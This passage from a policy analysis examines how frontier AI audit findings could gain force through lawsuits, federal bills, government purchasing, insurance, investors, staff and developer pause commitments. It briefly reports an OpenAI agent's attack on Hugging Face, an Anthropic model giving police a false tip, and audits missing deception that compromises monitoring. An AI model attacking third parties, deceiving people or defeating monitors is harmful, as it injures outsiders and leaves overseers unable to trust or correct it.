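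But the attack was public and had a victim, and Hugging Face detected it before OpenAI did. Audits mostly produce quieter findings, such as a report that a company skipped a test without causing any harm, and developers have learned less about what would happen after one of those.

The suit could also discourage openness among other developers, because OpenAI's own reports supplied some of the facts that Bonta now uses against it. But they might decide to disclose more, since the complaint also criticises OpenAI for what it did not disclose. Their response may depend on whether the court treats OpenAI's disclosures as a reason for leniency.

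### Other lawsuits

Fifteen state attorneys general have formally told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. This keeps evidence available for later cases but does not accuse OpenAI of a violation.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints were coordinated and that many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta that ended in a settlement over teenagers' use of social media. Florida had sued in June, alleging that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) also describes this case. None of these nine states has a frontier AI law like California's, so they too had to sue under other laws.

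Four non-profits have also prepared a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They are seeking court orders because private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law. Because the complaint covers incidents at several developers, including the false tip that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police, it partly answers OpenAI's objection that California singled it out.

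These cases make it more likely that a developer will face some legal consequence after a serious incident. But they are a poor substitute for a penalty tied to an audit. Judges decide them slowly, under laws not written for AI testing, and a developer cannot easily predict which of its weaknesses will lead to a lawsuit.

### Federal bills and federal pressure

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Barmann notes that one comprehensive bill has the support of OpenAI and Anthropic but remains stuck. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, members of Congress have made three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

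The proposals differ in what they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models, without being instructed to, harm third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

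Requiring approval before release would change the effect of a bad finding the most. Under the state laws, the attorney general must prove a violation after it has happened, and the model stays on sale in the meantime. Under Schiff's bill, a developer would have to wait to release a model until the regulator was satisfied, so delay would hurt the developer rather than the public.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the plan out of the bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois passed its AI safety law despite strong opposition from the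 administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

This opposition can weaken deterrence even if it never succeeds, because a developer that thinks a court or Congress may override the Illinois law before 2028 has less reason to prepare for the audits. The law lets a developer follow a federal standard instead if the state accepts that standard, including its audits, as at least substantially equivalent. Breaking the federal standard would then count as a violation in Illinois.

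The EU also faces pressure from Trump, who has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. The Commission still fined Google in July 2026, but ordering a leading American developer to withdraw its main model would be far more provocative.

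## What could give a frontier AI audit finding force without a statutory penalty?

An audit finding can cost a developer money even if no regulator acts on it, because customers, insurers, investors or staff may withdraw something the developer needs. This happens only if they learn of the finding, understand it and care enough to act, and if the developer can't replace what it loses. Few of these sources of pressure yet depend on safety audits, and several exist only as proposals.

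### What an audit could establish, and who would hear

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a system of private audits. Auditors would see non-public information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Each report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident the auditor is. The level is not a safety grade, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

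| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Outside access to one system, some internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
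| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Checks on computing hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time of writing. For now, an audit could catch carelessness but would probably miss a determined attempt to deceive. The fee of several million dollars is unlikely to be the obstacle, since OpenAI takes in roughly that much revenue in an hour.

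The developer's board, its senior executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and everyone else would get a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions. The developer could fix faults before publication, so outsiders might never hear of some of them. The audit can still have worked in those cases, because the prospect of publication may have prompted the fixes.

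Brundage and colleagues expect customers, insurers and investors to apply pressure until formal rules exist, but they doubt that market pressure alone will be enough. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could fine an auditor or withdraw its accreditation for bad work, but it would not make a developer act on a finding.

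### Government purchasing

A government customer can stop buying a model without proving that the developer broke the law. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, has a new AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause lets the government test a language model for safety, bias and truthfulness and suspend its use at any time, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Suppliers must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's guardrails. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

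Both accounts describe tests by the government and reports by the supplier, but no outside audit. Brundage and colleagues propose making audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

Agencies can also ask suppliers for evaluation results. But ExecutiveGov reports that the White House budget office has told them to avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy as things these evaluations might measure. A model could score well on all four even if its developer did little to prevent theft of the weights. The GSA clause applies only to AI the government buys, so it does not cover a model a developer keeps for its own research.

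A leading developer could probably survive without federal sales. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded several developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. In late 2026, $200 million is about a day and a half of OpenAI's revenue. Losing such a contract might hurt more if other customers took it as a warning.

Governments can also use their purchasing power against safety measures. A March 2026 draft of the GSA clause would have prohibited suppliers from maintaining safety restrictions, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The final clause still overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it.

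### Insurance

Insurers are better placed than most customers to use an audit. They can ask for the full report before offering cover, hire people who understand it and charge more if the developer refuses to share it.

Many insurers, however, are moving towards excluding AI risks altogether. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability cover, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use such exclusions. The number of insurers applying them may not be clear until policies come up for renewal, according to Carrier Management (2026).

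A business that loses its insurance cover may buy less AI, which would hurt developers. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to well-audited and badly audited models, so it gives developers no reason to act on a finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and that governments buy only from developers with explicit cover for AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) recommends four policies to help an AI insurance market develop, but all of these ideas are still proposals.

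Companies may not be able to buy enough insurance for the worst risks. Before listing its shares, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

A policy limit also reduces the insurer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million, a catastrophe would cost $50 billion, and a safeguard reduces the probability of a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The safeguard saves the public $50 million on average but saves the insurer only $500,000. The insurer would not discount the premium by more than $500,000, even if the auditor had measured the risk perfectly.

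### Business customers and cloud partners

Most business customers would see only the public summary of an audit. They can test whether a model does their work well, but they can't easily judge whether its developer could stop a spy from stealing it. A standard assurance level would help them compare developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that standardised audit reports similarly helped businesses trust cloud computing.

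Customers could also write their own conditions into contracts. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026) recommends copying parts of the GSA clause, including notice of model changes and a chance to test the replacement, but doesn't assume that private buyers have the GSA's bargaining power. A stronger contract might let a customer leave without a fee after a bad audit finding.

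Some contracts already make the developer pay for another party's losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover such losses without limit. An indemnity gives the developer more reason to fix what an auditor finds, although the customer it protects has less reason to study the audit. It does nothing for people outside the contract unless they can first make the customer pay.

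Cloud companies have more power over developers because they supply the computers that train and run the models. They have engineers who could understand a full audit report, and they could refuse to supply a developer without a satisfactory one. But they profit from the developer's growth. Amazon and Google, for example, provide computing to Anthropic, sell its models and have invested in it. If either cut Anthropic off, it would lose revenue and reduce the value of its stake. Neither is publicly known to have required a safety audit as a condition of supplying computing.

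### Investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Shareholders can now sell as soon as a finding worries them, and they can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important to its value. Securities law can also bring out facts that the AI safety laws don't require developers to publish. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission and the limits of its insurance.

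However, securities law does not require a developer to publish every bad finding. A danger to the public matters to investors mainly if it could reduce the company's profits. They also learn little from a broad warning that AI might cause a catastrophe, since it doesn't show whether a particular safeguard failed an audit last month.

Investors do not always punish companies for caution. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model to improve safety and security (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Other news may have contributed to the rise, and one day's trading is weak evidence. It also does not show how investors would react to a bad audit report. In studies of other industries, companies suffered far greater reputational losses for harming customers or investors than for harming third parties.

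### Staff

A developer's researchers can understand a technical finding better than most outsiders, and they are hard to replace. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The employees had power over the company, but they used it to overrule the board, not to enforce a safety finding.

Employees can act on an audit finding only if they know about it. If the developer shows the report only to a few executives, the people best able to judge it may never read it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give other employees a lightly redacted copy. For the highest assurance levels, they also suggest protected channels and rewards for people who report concealed information. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

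Financial interests may discourage staff from speaking up. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in the field own shares in frontier developers. A finding that delays a product can therefore reduce these experts' wealth. Someone who resigns in protest also loses the chance to influence the company from within, and the developer may replace them with someone less worried.

### Private lawsuits

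Suppose an auditor warns that a model can help people break into hospital computers. The developer releases it unchanged, and an attacker uses it against a hospital. The hospital could sue and demand the audit report, which would show that the developer knew about the risk. The developer would then find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and might have to pay more in damages.

A favourable audit report could help a developer defend itself against a negligence claim. Brundage and colleagues note that the standard of care for frontier AI is still unsettled, so evidence of independent checks could help show that the developer acted reasonably.

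Private lawsuits can cost developers much more than the fines in state AI laws. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 1,500 times California's maximum fine for a single violation, and Sellers reports that insurance did not fully cover it. But those plaintiffs could identify the books Anthropic had copied. A hospital suing a developer over an attack would have to show that the developer's model made a difference to the attack, and it might not know that an unfavourable audit existed. A developer could also have its lawyers commission the audit and then claim the report is confidential, although courts do not always accept this.

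Some proposals would limit the liability of developers that agree to audits. This might encourage more audits, but it would also weaken the threat of liability that gives audit findings force. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad exemption in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off.

### Promises to delay or withhold a model

A developer can also say in advance what it will do if a model fails a test. Anthropic did this in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

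Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has sections on risk reports and their external review, but these do not restore the promise to pause. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth much.

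Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only while it stays in the policy. This is true even under state laws that require developers to follow their published frameworks, because developers can change the frameworks.

A contract like the Bangladesh Accord would be harder to change. A developer could promise a government customer that it would withhold any model that failed a specified test, and agree to pay damages if it released the model anyway. No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed such a contract.

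A developer may slow down without having promised to, as Anthropic did in November 2026. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). These changes were probably expensive, so competition does not rule out every voluntary delay. But Anthropic chose the timing itself and said it was not responding to a specific incident, so the delay is not evidence that an audit finding could have forced one.

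Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also newly committed to waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Outsiders would need access to the company's internal records to check this. In the essay announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for binding rules that would require testing by governments or licensed third parties and block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

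### Harm to strangers and a shortage of suppliers

Most of these channels work poorly for catastrophic risks because the people in danger have nothing to withdraw from the developer. Suppose a bank gains $10 million a year from the best model and would gain $7 million from the next best. An auditor finds a weakness in the best model that will cost the bank an average of $1 million a year. The bank keeps the model, because switching would give up $3 million a year to avoid a $1 million loss. If the weakness instead exposes the public to an average loss of $1 billion a year but does not affect the bank, the bank has no financial reason to switch.

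Only a few developers offer comparable models. A customer who leaves one of them over a bad audit finding could end up with a model that has the same weakness, or one that nobody has examined as closely. Auditing more developers would help customers compare the alternatives.

Government buyers and a developer's employees are partial exceptions, because they may act on a danger to strangers even when doing so is against their own interests. A government is supposed to protect people who are not the developer's customers, and some employees joined because they worry about catastrophic risks. Strangers can also sue, but mostly after the harm has happened, and a developer cannot pay damages that exceed its wealth.

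### Can several weak channels add up?

A developer may fix a problem because of several small threats even if none would be enough alone. Suppose a fix costs $30 million and a bad finding would have these consequences, with all figures invented for illustration:

| Source of pressure | Chance of acting | Cost to the developer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government buyers | 20% | $50m | $10m |
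| Insurers | 100% | $5m | $5m |
| Business customers | 5% | $200m | $10m |
| Private lawsuits | 2% | $500m | $10m |
| **Total** | | | **$35m** |

The total exceeds the cost of the fix, so the developer should make the fix. The channels could also strengthen each other. For example, if governments required insurance and insurers required audits, a developer that refused an audit would lose both its insurance and its government sales.

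However, all four pressures depend on someone outside the company learning about the problem. If the developer can keep the finding secret, it avoids most of the $35 million cost. It can also avoid the cost by commissioning an audit that leaves out the faulty part of its business, which might be much cheaper than fixing the problem.

Brundage and colleagues take seriously the risk that companies might look for lenient auditors or agree on a scope too narrow to uncover serious problems. An auditor could truthfully report that a public chatbot is well controlled without examining a more dangerous model in the company's research network. The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model of this kind.

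Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms for audits and a public statement of what the auditor examined. They also say auditors should be free to widen their inquiry, and should draw unfavourable conclusions if a developer refuses access without good reason. They would move away from letting developers choose and pay auditors directly, because auditors may want repeat business.

Customers and insurers would need to be as suspicious of a narrow audit as of a bad finding. If they react only to bad findings, a developer does better by not looking for problems. The developer gains much less from a narrow scope if customers and insurers also demand better terms when an audit is missing or leaves out important systems.
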